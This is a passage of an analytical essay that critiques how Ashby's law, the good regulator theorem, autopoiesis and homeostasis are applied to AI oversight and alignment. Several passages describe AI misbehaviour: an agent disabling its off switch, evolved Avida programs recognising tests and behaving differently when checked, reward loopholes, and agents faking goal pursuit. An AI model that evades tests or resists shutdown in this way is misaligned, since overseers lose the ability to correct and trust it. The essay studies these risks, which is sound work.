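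Ashby's law relates three quantities, and this inequality has lost one of them, the outcomes. Under Ashby's assumption, a regulator can succeed every time only if

responses × acceptable outcomes ≥ disturbances

This matches the CASE version only when exactly one outcome is acceptable. The helmsman with 3 responses to 12 drifts fails the CASE test. But if the channel is wide enough for the boat to be 3 metres off course without harm, there are four acceptable outcomes. Since 3 × 4 = 12, the helmsman then succeeds every time. Only variety that would push the outcome out of tolerance needs a response. For example, a customer service agent can word the same refund email in thousands of ways, but a supervisor who cares whether the refund was correct doesn't need a separate response to each wording.

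The CASE argument also depends on Ashby's assumption that no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. Suppose the boat has an anchor that holds it in place in any wind. The table then has a column with the same outcome in all 12 rows, and a helmsman with that one response needs no others. Halting AI agents can work the same way. A building with 100 light switches has about 10³⁰ possible settings, but turning off the main breaker darkens the building whatever the setting. Telukunta and colleagues themselves recommend such controls, including switches that stop a whole fleet and circuit breakers that kill and quarantine a misbehaving agent.

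Halting an agent stops its useful work and doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending emails. The halt also has to come in time, and it might fail if the system could resist it. People therefore usually want to stop only the harmful actions. That takes just two responses, stopping an action or allowing it, but the supervisor has to know when to use each.

Entropy is a poor guide to how hard it is to tell whether an action is harmful. If one action in 100 is harmful, the answer has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, however many forms the actions take, but a supervisor might still need an hour of reading to find it. Entropy depends on the number of possible answers and their probabilities, not on the work of finding the right one.

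Telukunta and colleagues are still right to worry about scale. They describe a "zero-touch deployment paradox", in which a company that automates the launch of new agents soon has more than its supervisors can handle. The number of possible interactions grows even faster, since 10 agents form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. But simple arithmetic is a better basis for this worry than requisite variety. If a fleet takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs a minute for each, an eight-hour shift covers 480, or less than 5%. Whether that is enough depends on three things a company could measure: how often the other actions do harm, how much of the harm people can undo, and how well the reviewer chooses what to check.

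Measuring V(agents) is much harder, because the number depends on how finely one divides behaviour. One auditor might count differently worded refund emails as a single behaviour and another as thousands. The three empirical studies in *The CASE Framework* don't settle how to count, since they concern the course of documented failures, the coverage of 22 software tools and the maturity of 35 deployments.

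### Two more careful uses

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It distinguishes a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. A heating system that could warm the house in a blizzard has less effective variety if someone has configured it never to run at full power. The paper is right that Ashby's law concerns effective variety, because a response the regulator never uses can't change the outcome. The distinction is useful for oversight because an emergency stop that staff are afraid to press increases only the supervisors' intrinsic variety.

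They use "variety" more loosely. They say a heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, but it actually lacks power. A heater with 100 feeble settings has more variety than one with a single strong setting, but only the strong one will warm the house. They also require a system's effective variety to meet "the variety of the environment", which again leaves out how much variation is harmless.

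Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, asks when a record of what AI agents did can establish a legally important fact. Janssen's version of the law of requisite variety requires a regulator to match only the variety "that must be compensated", so it need not match harmless variation. Janssen uses the law to argue that a single audit is the wrong kind of instrument for agents that keep choosing new courses of action, and adds that this "is an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

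The main argument of the report would stand without the law. Suppose one agent is allowed to read confidential files about a deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. It would be a violation for information from the files to reach the desk, but nobody can tell whether it did from a log that records only the reading and the sending. Janssen also describes an experiment in which three panels of experts answer such questions. One panel gets bare logs, another gets logs that show where information came from, and the third gets logs that also label it by legal category. The report gives no results yet, but Janssen would accept that the claim was false or trivial if the panel with bare logs did as well as the panel with the fullest ones.

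### What Conant and Ashby proved

The second theorem comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). In their set-up, a system *S* takes various states with fixed probabilities. A regulator *R* responds to each state, perhaps with some randomness, and the state and response together determine an outcome *Z*. They count regulation as successful when the entropy H(*Z*) is as small as possible, meaning the outcome is as predictable as the regulator can make it.

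Suppose that in some state the regulator tosses a coin between two responses that lead to different outcomes. If it instead always chose the response whose outcome is already more common overall, the distribution of outcomes would be more lopsided and its entropy lower, so the regulator that tosses a coin isn't optimal. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) works through a case with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them gets one outcome five-sixths of the time and another one-sixth of the time, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. Without the coin, it gets the same outcome every time, and the entropy is 0.

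An optimal regulator might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex and consider only the simplest optimal regulators. The theorem proves only that such a regulator's response is a function of the system's state, so the response can be predicted from the state. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping". They conclude that designers of regulators must now make models, and that a brain, as far as it regulates well and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

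The 1970 definition counts a regulator as a model if its response is a function of the system's state, which can be much less than a model in the usual sense. For example, a helmsman who drops anchor in every wind gets the same outcome each time. The response is a constant function of the wind, so the helmsman counts as a model of the wind without needing any information about it. The word "every" in the title is also wrong, since Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, only needlessly complex. Their proof assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state, so it doesn't cover inferring the state from incomplete evidence, which is what people usually want a model for. Their definition of good regulation also requires only that the outcome be predictable, so a thermostat that reliably held a living room at 350 °F (177 °C) would count as a perfect regulator.

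The theorem therefore gives little support to the claims that recent writers on AI base on it. Telukunta and colleagues infer from it that an oversight system must contain a model of the agents, and that in practice supervisors should work from summaries of the agents' intentions, permitted behaviour and deviations. Chin and colleagues cite it for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment. Such models may well be useful, but a supervisor can get a perfectly predictable outcome without knowing anything about the agents, by keeping them all switched off. Janssen relies on the theorem less, applying it only to supervisors who can affect what happens next and drawing no conclusion from it about what their model should contain. Even this relies on the theorem too much, because a supervisor who keeps every agent switched off also meets Janssen's condition.

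### When a regulator has to store a model

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) suggested that Conant and Ashby's paper had the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper, then looked for conditions under which something like the title would be true.

Wentworth first replaces the regulator's perfect view of the state with evidence *X*, and the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If two pieces of evidence imply the same probabilities for the state, the same actions are optimal for both. So an optimal regulator with no needless variation acts as if it had calculated P(*S* | *X*), the probabilities of the states given the evidence, and chosen its action from those probabilities alone. It need not actually calculate them, since a table that lists an action for each piece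 of evidence would produce the same behaviour.

Wentworth adds an information bottleneck to get a model inside the regulator. The regulator receives the evidence, stores something in a memory *M*, and loses access to the evidence. It then receives the decision it faces and has to act on what it stored. For example, a forecaster studies the weather data in the morning and keeps only a short note. If the only question in the afternoon will be whether to carry an umbrella, the note can be "yes" or "no". But if someone may offer a bet on rain at any odds, the forecaster has to write down the probability. Forecasts of 60% and 70% both favour the umbrella, but a bet worth taking only above 65% should be accepted at 70% and declined at 60%.

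Wentworth's result requires four conditions: the regulator decides optimally, information arrives in at least two stages, the regulator stores as little as it can, and the later decisions vary enough that every difference in the probabilities affects at least one of them. Under these conditions, the regulator's memory must hold P(*S* | *X*), in some encoding, and nothing else.

Neural networks meet these conditions only roughly. Training doesn't make their decisions optimal, and a network with spare capacity can memorise the evidence instead of summarising it. The result still gives researchers a reason to look for stored probabilities inside a network that performs well on many different tasks. It doesn't show what the network will do with those probabilities, because a helpful forecaster and a saboteur who faced equally varied decisions would need to store the same forecast.

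Wentworth wasn't sure whether the simpler "as if" result also held for regulators that minimise entropy, because the best choice in one situation can depend on the choices in others. If a regulator always makes a room hot on Mondays and cold on Tuesdays, the temperature is perfectly predictable on either day, but the mixture of the two has an entropy of 1 bit. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves that the result does hold, even when the evidence is incomplete and the outcome is partly random. As before, the proof assumes that the regulator reaches the minimum and has no needless complexity. The paper also explains that the theorem limits only how outputs depend on inputs, so any internal arrangement that produces those outputs will do. A commenter objected that a room thermostat regulates perfectly well without modelling anything, and the author replied that the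 theorem concerns a toy model and won't help anyone build thermostats.

Control engineers have a stricter theorem, the internal model principle. In Ruffini's summary (*The Algorithmic Regulator*, 2025), a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must, under certain conditions, contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a cruise control that holds a car at exactly the right speed on any steady slope needs a part that adds up past errors. This part keeps up a constant push after the error reaches zero, matching the slope's constant pull. However, the controller needs to copy only the disturbance, and the classic proof covers only linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes.

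Ruffini looks for a more general result by measuring the complexity of a system's output as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose turning on a regulator makes the output Δ bits simpler. Ruffini proves that any particular combination of world and regulator then has a very low probability if the two share much less than Δ bits of information. He infers that a successful regulator very probably carries information about its world. The proof doesn't support this inference, because it limits the probability of each combination separately. With the off switch, a single "off" signal could silence an enormous number of different complicated worlds while sharing almost no information with any of them. Each of these worlds is improbable, but their probabilities add up.

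### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots, have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) accounts for these agents by redefining what it means to have a model.

The setup consists of an agent and its environment, two deterministic machines that affect each other in discrete steps. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states in which the agent counts as meeting its goal. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty subset of the good set is closed, meaning that the pair never leaves the subset once inside it.

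Suppose a thermostat's goal is to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C, and the temperature rises by one degree at each step while the heater is on and falls by one degree while it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 24 °C and on at 20 °C. The combinations "on, with the room at 20 to 23" and "off, with the room at 21 to 24" then form a closed collection, meaning that a system that starts in one of these combinations stays among them. An observer can interpret the "on" state as a belief that the room is between 20 and 23 °C, and the "off" state as a belief that it is between 21 and 24 °C.

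Virgo and colleagues prove that this always works. A collection is closed exactly when the beliefs an observer reads off it in this way change consistently, like those of a person who reasons from each new observation and sometimes forgets details. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, even if it can't fully observe its environment. This theorem is more general than the one from 1970 and needs fewer assumptions, but the beliefs depend on the observer's interpretation as much as on the machine.

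The beliefs can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always that the door is in one of the positions the doorstop allows. The theorem covers the doorstop as well as a detective whose beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must begin by building a model, since someone can design a good doorstop without one.

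This theorem does not show what an AI system wants, because the observer chooses the goal at the start and many choices work equally well. The same thermostat is also a good regulator for the goal of keeping the room below 100 °C. Apart from a technical detail, the definition treats agent and environment alike, so an observer could decide that the room was regulating the thermostat.

### Extracting a world model from an agent

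The result with the most direct bearing on AI is a proof by Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, that agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals need an internal representation of the world. These agents are an exception to a claim the roboticist Rodney Brooks made in 1991. He argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need such a representation, because the world is its own best model.

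They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal of up to *n* steps, and its chance of achieving the goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

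The method is to give the agent a choice and watch what it does. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer. If it goes to look for the engineer, it is acting as though the repair were less likely to succeed. An experimenter could similarly offer a robot two ways to succeed: a door opens on at most *k* of 100 pushes, or it opens on more than *k*. The value of *k* at which the robot switches from one to the other reveals roughly how often it expects the door to open. If the true probability is *p*, the error of an estimate extracted by their algorithm is at most

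√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *p* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, this is about 0.07, and for *n* = 10,001 it is about 0.007. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's behaviour yields no useful estimate if the agent optimises only the immediate result of its next action. In experiments, they recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the competence the theorem assumes.

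In principle, safety researchers could use this to extract an agent's expectations from its choices, without examining the network's internals, and check whether it had learned something false about a dangerous situation. But the guarantee is weakest for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 times, then with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1 the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still treat the accident as impossible. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes permanent damage, including the accidents people most want to prevent.

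The theorem doesn't help discover an agent's goals, because the experimenter supplies them. It assumes that the agent competently pursues whatever goal it is given, and for those goals this is already most of what an alignment proposal is meant to achieve. An agent that only pretended to pursue the given goals could make choices that misrepresented what it expected to happen.

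## Autopoiesis, and a 2026 proposal to evolve intelligence instead of training it

Unlike Ashby's law, which came with a proof, autopoiesis came with a definition and a computer simulation that other researchers could rebuild and check. Writers on AI have since drawn very different conclusions from the concept. One holds that no program can be a true agent, another that we should build AI to resemble living people, and a third that intelligence evolved in an artificial ecology couldn't game human intentions.

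Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components. By interacting, these components keep regenerating the network and set it apart as a distinct thing in space. Randall Beer, in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), calls these two requirements self-production and self-individuation. A living cell meets both, but chemicals that catalysed one another's production throughout a pond would meet only the first, because they would have no boundary of their own.

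Maturana and Varela held that something is alive if and only if it has this organisation in physical space. A simulated cell is therefore not alive, however well it maintains itself. The definition doesn't require reproduction or evolution, so a sterile mule counts as alive.

### A simulated cell that repairs its membrane

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, illustrated the definition with a very simple simulated cell. Von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, describes a later version of the simulation. It runs on a flat grid whose opposite edges join up. Each position holds a substrate particle, a catalyst, a link or a hole, and particles move by swapping places with random neighbours. The chemistry consists of three reactions:

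- A catalyst turns two substrate particles into a link and is itself unchanged.
- Neighbouring links bond to each other, with at most two bonds each, and so form chains.
- Links disintegrate at random and lose their bonds.

A chain that closes on itself around a catalyst forms a membrane. Substrate can pass through it, but links and catalysts can't. The catalyst therefore keeps making links from incoming substrate, and they build up inside. When a link in the membrane disintegrates, a loose link will probably drift into the gap and bond to the broken ends.

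Barry McMullin (1997) tried to rebuild the simulation from its published description and found significant discrepancies between the algorithm and the reported results. McMullin and Varela (1997) then discovered that the description had left out a rule on which the whole effect depended. They found it only by examining unpublished source code for an early version of the program. The rule inhibits bonding between two links if either is next to a link that already has two bonds. Without it, the loose links inside the cell tend to bond to one another, and since bonded links can't move, few are left to repair the membrane.

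For 23 years, then, anyone who followed the published account exactly would probably not have got a cell that repaired itself. The omission is embarrassing, but it counts in the simulation's favour that someone could find it. The verbal definition doesn't specify any particular rules, so nobody could have found that one was missing.

The simulation did not settle whether its cells are autopoietic, and von Kamp denies that the original ones are. When the membrane has a gap, the loose ends of the chain don't interact with each other and may never rejoin. A human observer sees a boundary with a hole in it, but no rule in the simulated chemistry depends on the hole being part of a boundary. The catalyst is also a problem, because no reaction produces it. Varela, Maturana and Uribe's six-point checklist for recognising autopoietic systems makes an exception for permanent ingredients like this,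 but von Kamp thinks the exception contradicts the circular production that is central to the definition.

Von Kamp extended the simulation so that cells could grow and divide, and counts the new cells as autopoietic. Someone who accepted the exception and tolerated brief gaps would count the original cells too. So two careful people can agree about what every particle does and still disagree about whether the definition applies.

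### Counting the ways a glider can survive

Beer's work on the Game of Life made part of the concept much more precise. The Game of Life is a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. All the others end up off. A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. The squares stay in place, and the pattern travels because its front edge switches new squares on while old ones behind it switch off.

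Beer treats each update of a square as a process that turns the square on, turns it off or leaves it unchanged. The result of each process helps trigger others at the next step, and a glider's processes form a closed network. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, maps the full network of 352 processes and 5,912 links. It also identifies the 32 processes that produce only "waste", squares that the glider sheds as it moves.

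From the network they worked out exactly which surroundings a glider can survive. The relevant region, including the glider, covers 78 squares. About 144,000 trillion arrangements of those squares have a glider in the middle, and about 183 trillion of them, or roughly one in 786, still have a glider after the next step. A glider is therefore very fragile in random surroundings, though in an empty grid it lasts forever.

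These figures depend on what counts as survival. Beer and colleagues count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, and they acknowledge that the figures would change if a glider that re-formed immediately counted as the same one. As with the gap in the membrane, the definition of autopoiesis doesn't specify how much damage an individual can take and still be the same individual. Somebody has to decide that before survival can be counted. It is also unclear how to apply the method to systems that vary continuously.

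### Can an algorithm be an agent?

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from autopoiesis that no algorithm can be a true agent. Organisms manufacture themselves, so they have the goal of continuing to exist without anyone giving it to them. An algorithm runs on instructions, data and objectives that people supply, so its goals always come from outside. Jaeger holds that general intelligence requires setting one's own goals. He concludes that artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely within the present approach to AI, and that discussion should focus on the dangers and opportunities of narrow tools.

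The glider is a possible counterexample, since it is entirely algorithmic and, on Beer's reading, produces and bounds itself. Jaeger could answer that a glider doesn't manufacture anything physical. That answer is consistent, but it shows that "true agent" here partly means "thing that physically builds itself". By definition, a program isn't an agent in that sense, so nothing programs do could be evidence for or against the claim.

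Jaeger also makes testable claims about what algorithms can do. He accepts that they can reason, solve problems and learn, at least in part, but says they can't meet four other requirements of general intelligence: common sense, defining and adjusting goals, handling ambiguous situations, and creating new representations of what they know. Progress in AI has since weakened this part of his argument. By late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work from loosely worded requests, set themselves intermediate goals and revise them when something fails. AI systems have also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

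A defender can call all of this mimicry, and Jaeger did allow that algorithms might outdo people at specific tasks. But if everything AI could do counts as mimicry, the argument can't be used to predict what AI will be able to do. Jaeger's boldest forecast is that general intelligence, if it is ever created, will come out of a biological laboratory. That forecast avoids the problem, at least if someone says in advance what would count as general intelligence.

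The advice to concentrate on narrow tools doesn't follow even if Jaeger is right about agency. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Cannon quotes in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it has a reason to disable its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Its objective came from outside and it doesn't manufacture anything, but it could still stop a person from switching it off. Similarly, even if language models lack a drive to survive because they are allopoietic, as Heylighen argues, they could still resist being switched off in order to achieve an objective.

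### Making AI more like us

Cannon uses the same biology to propose making AI as similar to humans as possible. The proposal draws on enactivism, a school of cognitive science that traces the mind back to an organism's activity of keeping itself alive. Some molecules are food to a cell, some are poison and most don't matter, depending on what the cell needs. Cannon argues that a being's values depend on what is relevant to it, which in turn depends on what kind of being it is. Beings of a similar kind should therefore have similar values.

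In practice, this would mean giving an AI a body, a place in a physical and social environment, tools that extend its reach, and a precarious existence that it has to maintain. Cannon hopes such a system would understand which problem people want solved. A machine told to solve climate change might eliminate humans, but a system with our sense of relevance would see that this doesn't solve the problem people meant.

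Similar beings can still want the same thing for themselves. Two castaways with one bottle of water might fight over it because they are so alike and value it for the same reason. Enactivism makes this problem worse, because the relevance it describes is relevance to one's own survival. An AI built on Cannon's principles would have self-preservation from the start, whereas Russell worried that it would appear as a by-product of some other goal.

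Self-maintenance doesn't guarantee a sense of what is relevant, either. Beer and colleagues point out that a glider can't sense the outermost squares that help determine whether it survives. A glider is only a toy, but if it is autopoietic, the understanding Cannon wants requires something more than autopoiesis.

Cannon admits that the proposal guarantees nothing, since humans are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons that threaten them all. Cannon also suspects that a more human-like AI would lose some of the advantages of a tireless machine. The remaining claim is that similarity helps to some extent, but there is no measure of similarity to test it with. A first test could compare two household robots with the same training, only one of which has a fragile body and limited energy to look after. If the owners rejected that robot's solutions just as often as the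 other's, that would be evidence against the proposal.

### RECLAIM, an ecology of small networks

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) proposes evolving AI systems instead of training them. Zare argues that invented facts, flattery and reward hacking all arise because developers optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Evolution produced the human brain without any such objective, so Zare suggests a simulated ecology called RECLAIM, which exists only as a design so far.

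The ecology is a grid whose edges join up, as in the 1974 simulation. Its units are small neural networks that start with 5 to 50 nodes. Data flows across the grid as number sequences, text, waveforms and random noise. At each step, a unit receives some data, compares it with its previous prediction, and predicts what will come next. It also emits a signal that its neighbours can take in as data.

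Each unit has a store of energy. It gains energy by predicting accurately with few active nodes, and loses energy by computing and by existing. The program deletes a unit whose energy reaches zero. A unit that has accumulated enough energy, typically twice its starting amount, can place a mutated copy of itself in an empty neighbouring position and give the copy half its energy.

Zare calls the units autopoietic and says that each has a Markov blanket, a boundary of inputs and outputs through which all influence between the unit and its surroundings passes. The units don't meet the 1974 definition of autopoiesis, because the program supplies both their nodes and their boundaries. Zare openly uses the word in a weaker sense, to mean that a unit continues to exist only through its own activity, which also applies to a shop that closes when it runs out of money.

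The energy rule is

*E*(*t* + 1) = *E*(*t*) + *αCV* − *βK* − *γ*

Here *E* is the unit's energy, *V* is the volume of data it processes, *K* is the amount of computation it does, and *γ* is a fixed cost of staying alive. The researcher sets *α*, *β* and *γ*. The remaining term, *C*, is what Zare calls the compression ratio:

*C* = (size of the input / number of active nodes) × e^(−error)

Suppose the input is 10 numbers, *V* is also 10, and *α* is 1. A unit that predicts with an error of 0.1 using five active nodes has *C* = 2 × 0.905 = 1.81, so it gains 18.1 units of energy. If computing uses 5 units and staying alive uses another 5, it ends the step with 8.1 more than it had.

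In ordinary terms, RECLAIM is an evolutionary algorithm that selects small neural networks for their ability to predict their inputs with little computation. The networks also learn during their lifetimes. When a step brings in more energy than the computing uses, the program strengthens the connections that were active, and when it brings in less, the program weakens them. Zare calls this "a generalized reinforcement scheme". The energy surplus serves as a reward, although Zare presents the framework as having none.

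The proposal still has content after translation. Zare expects a food chain to form in which some units live off raw data, others live off their signals, and so on upwards, with each level forcing the others to keep adapting. This is a specific idea for keeping evolution from stalling, a known difficulty in artificial life, and someone could try it.

### Gaming the energy equation

Zare anticipates three ways in which a unit might earn energy without doing anything clever. It could copy its input straight through, but the nodes needed for copying would cost too much to run. It could memorise a short repeating pattern, but the data drift over time, and units that crowd onto an easy source have to share it. Or it could shrink to a single active node, which makes the ratio in *C* as large as possible. Zare rules this out with a condition on the settings:

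*α* × size of the input × e^(−error of a trivial unit) < *γ*

The condition omits *V*, though the energy equation multiplies the gain by it. Suppose a unit with one active node always predicts the average, and the data have a variance of 1, so its mean squared error is 1. The left side of the condition is then 10 × 0.368 = 3.68. This is less than the 5 needed for maintenance, so according to the condition the unit should starve. But the energy equation multiplies 3.68 by a *V* of 10, which gives the unit 36.8. If it uses 1 for computing, its net gain for the step is 30.8, nearly four times that of the unit that predicts well.

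Raising the maintenance cost to 37 kills the trivial unit, which then loses 1.2 per step, but the good predictor loses 23.9 per step and dies sooner. With these figures, a unit that predicts perfectly with *n* active nodes gains 100/*n*, which is less than 36.8 whenever *n* is three or more. So any maintenance cost high enough to kill the trivial unit on this data would also kill every unit with three or more active nodes, even perfect predictors.

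Zare could repair this, for instance by adding up the errors across the 10 numbers instead of averaging them, which would penalize bad guesses far more heavily. But there may be other loopholes. Units can gain energy by predicting their neighbours' signals without taking any from the neighbours, because the ecology doesn't conserve energy between units. Two neighbours that each emitted a constant signal could predict each other perfectly with one active node apiece. At the volumes in the example, each would gain up to 100 energy a step. Drift in the outside data wouldn't stop them, because they would be predicting each other's signals instead.

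Whether units would evolve to do either of these things is unknown. Running a simulation could answer this fairly quickly, and its designer would then presumably change the equation again.

### Teachers and gravity

Zare claims that RECLAIM makes specification gaming against human intent "structurally impossible", because the energy equation doesn't mention human intent and so leaves no gap between intent and measurement for a unit to exploit. Zare considers the objection that the energy equation is a fitness function by another name, and concedes that it does select, but replies that it selects as an environment does. An exam mark is a stand-in for what a student understands, and students can exploit the difference. Gravity also "selects", in that badly built towers fall down, but whether a tower stays up isn't a stand-in for anything else.

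This argument has some merit. If no human rates the units, a unit gains nothing by flattering people, so the ecology would avoid one well-known problem. Zare is also right that a selection process needn't serve anyone's purpose.

But this selection process does serve a purpose. Zare wants energy to go to "genuine compression", and describes the ratio of input size to active nodes as an "efficiently computable proxy" for an ideal measure that would take too long to calculate. Zare includes the condition against shrinking to one node because a unit might otherwise satisfy the equation without doing what Zare wants, whereas a physical law like gravity needs no such safeguard. Zare also hopes for increasingly complex cognition, but admits that the equation may favour minimal survival strategies instead.

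RECLAIM avoids departing from the goals people would have for such a system only because it doesn't include any, and that doesn't make it aligned. Suppose a bank wanted an evolved population to detect fraud. Somebody would have to choose data and energy requirements that favoured detecting fraud, or keep the populations that did it well and discard the rest. Either approach would reintroduce a measure that could differ from what the bank intended.

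Zare also aims to create conditions in which harmful behaviour is "energetically unsustainable". The energy equation has terms for prediction, computing and staying alive, but none for harm. A unit that predicted its inputs well would thrive even if it harmed people. To make harm reduce a unit's energy, a designer would have to measure harm, and that measure would be a proxy for human judgement.

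### What evolved programs have already done

Researchers have evolved programs and simulated creatures for decades, and many of the results surprised them. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected first-hand accounts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one case, simulated creatures evolved a twitch that accumulated errors in the physics simulation and let them swim at impossible speeds. In another, creatures pushed parts of their bodies through the floor between two time steps and gained free energy when the simulator forced those parts back out.

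Zare could object that these creatures were under evaluative selection, because the experimenters scored them on how well they moved. A case from Avida is harder to dismiss, because Avida is a system of self-copying programs that compete for space, and Zare cites it as a forerunner of RECLAIM. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to prevent the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate held steady for a while and then began to rise. The programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves when they received them.

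Ofria made the inputs in the test match those in the main environment. The programs then evolved to use their speed-up only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test and copied themselves quickly afterwards.

The programs in Avida defeated Ofria's intention even though it wasn't part of the simulated physics, and they didn't need to understand it to do so. Programs that behaved one way during tests and another way outside them left more copies, which is the kind of selection by survival that Zare recommends. The same thing could happen if people evolved a RECLAIM population and tested it before using it, and Zare's argument gives no reason to think it wouldn't.

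### Six predictions, none about alignment

Zare lists six outcomes that would support the framework. Units should come to specialise in particular kinds of data, fewer of them should process random noise over time, and a measurable food chain should form. Separate runs should produce genetically different populations, the networks should grow larger on average, and the energy used for each reduction in error should steadily fall. Zare also proposes fair comparisons with ordinary evolution of neural networks and with a version of RECLAIM whose units don't learn during their lifetimes.

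These are real predictions, but some could fail more easily than others. Avoiding noise follows almost directly from an equation that rewards prediction, and separate runs of nearly any evolutionary system with random mutations will diverge. Growth in the networks would be more impressive, because the equation penalizes computation and rewards having few active nodes. A food chain with several levels would also be significant, provided that its upper levels weren't just feeding on constant signals.

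All six could come true and researchers still wouldn't know whether the units would do what people want. As Zare states it, the alignment claim can't be tested, because even a unit that did something terrible wouldn't have departed from any intention in the energy equation. To test a claim about alignment, researchers would have to give evolved populations a task, define cheating beforehand, and compare how often the populations cheated with how often conventionally trained networks did. They would first need a way to tell the units what the task was, and Zare lists communicating with such an alien system as an open question.

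## Homeostasis as a design for goals that can be satisfied

RECLAIM leaves human goals out of the system. Homeostasis, a less drastic idea from biology, keeps the goals but gives each one a set point, so both too much and too little count as failures. Supporters of homeostatic AI would replace "make as many paperclips as possible" with "keep about 100 paperclips in the bin". The agent should then stop when it has enough, and if it has several set points, it should work on whichever variable is furthest from its set point.

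### Drive and reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, connected this to homeostasis by defining reward as the meeting of a bodily need. The agent's "drive" is a single number for how far its variables are from their set points. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, write it as

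*D* = (|*h*₁\* − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*h*₂\* − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

Here each *h* is a current level, each *h*\* is its set point, and the designer chooses *n* and *m*. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

reward = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

Dulberg and colleagues used *n* = 4, *m* = 2 and set points of 5. An agent with a food level of 4 and a water level of 2 is short of food by 1 and of water by 3, so its drive is √(1⁴ + 3⁴) = 9.06. One unit of water lowers the drive to √(1⁴ + 2⁴) = 4.12, for a reward of 4.93. One unit of food instead lowers it only to 9, for a reward of 0.06. A second unit of food would put the agent 1 over its set point and raise the drive back to 9.06, for a reward of −0.06.

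Food can't make up for the missing water, because even a perfect food level leaves the drive at 9, and eating ten units of food would raise it to about 81. If the reward were the sum of the two levels, ten units of food would be worth more than three of water, and an agent that lived beside the food might never drink.

The formula also gives the agent no reason to make itself hungry for the pleasure of eating again. If the drive goes from 9 to 4, up to 6 and then down to 0, the rewards are 5, −2 and 6, which add up to 9. This total is the starting drive minus the final one, so it can never exceed the starting drive. Designers usually discount later rewards, counting each slightly less than one a step earlier. Maximizing total reward then means keeping the drive low throughout, with early steps counting most. Keramati and Gutkin prove a result of this kind, that seeking reward is equivalent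 to seeking physiological stability.

### Enough, and the certainty of enough

A set point is a peak in the reward function. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) restates Keramati and Gutkin's problem as maximising the expected value of minus the drive, so a homeostatic agent is still a maximiser. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) acknowledges that changing a sign turns minimising into maximising, but notes that minimising a quantity that can't go below zero suggests a definite end, while maximising suggests an open-ended pursuit. For this reason, Harry Klopf argued in 1982 that theories of homeostasis were too limiting to explain intelligence, but the same limit is what makes homeostasis attractive to someone worried about runaway AI.

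The limit applies to the variable, but the agent may still put unlimited effort into protecting it. An agent at its target of exactly 100 paperclips can still improve the odds of staying there. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will take the paperclips, which would raise the drive from 0 to 9. The expected drive is then 0.09. A guard who cuts the risk to 0.1% would lower the expected drive by 0.081, and a fortress might lower it slightly more. If these precautions have no downside for the agent, it should take all of them.

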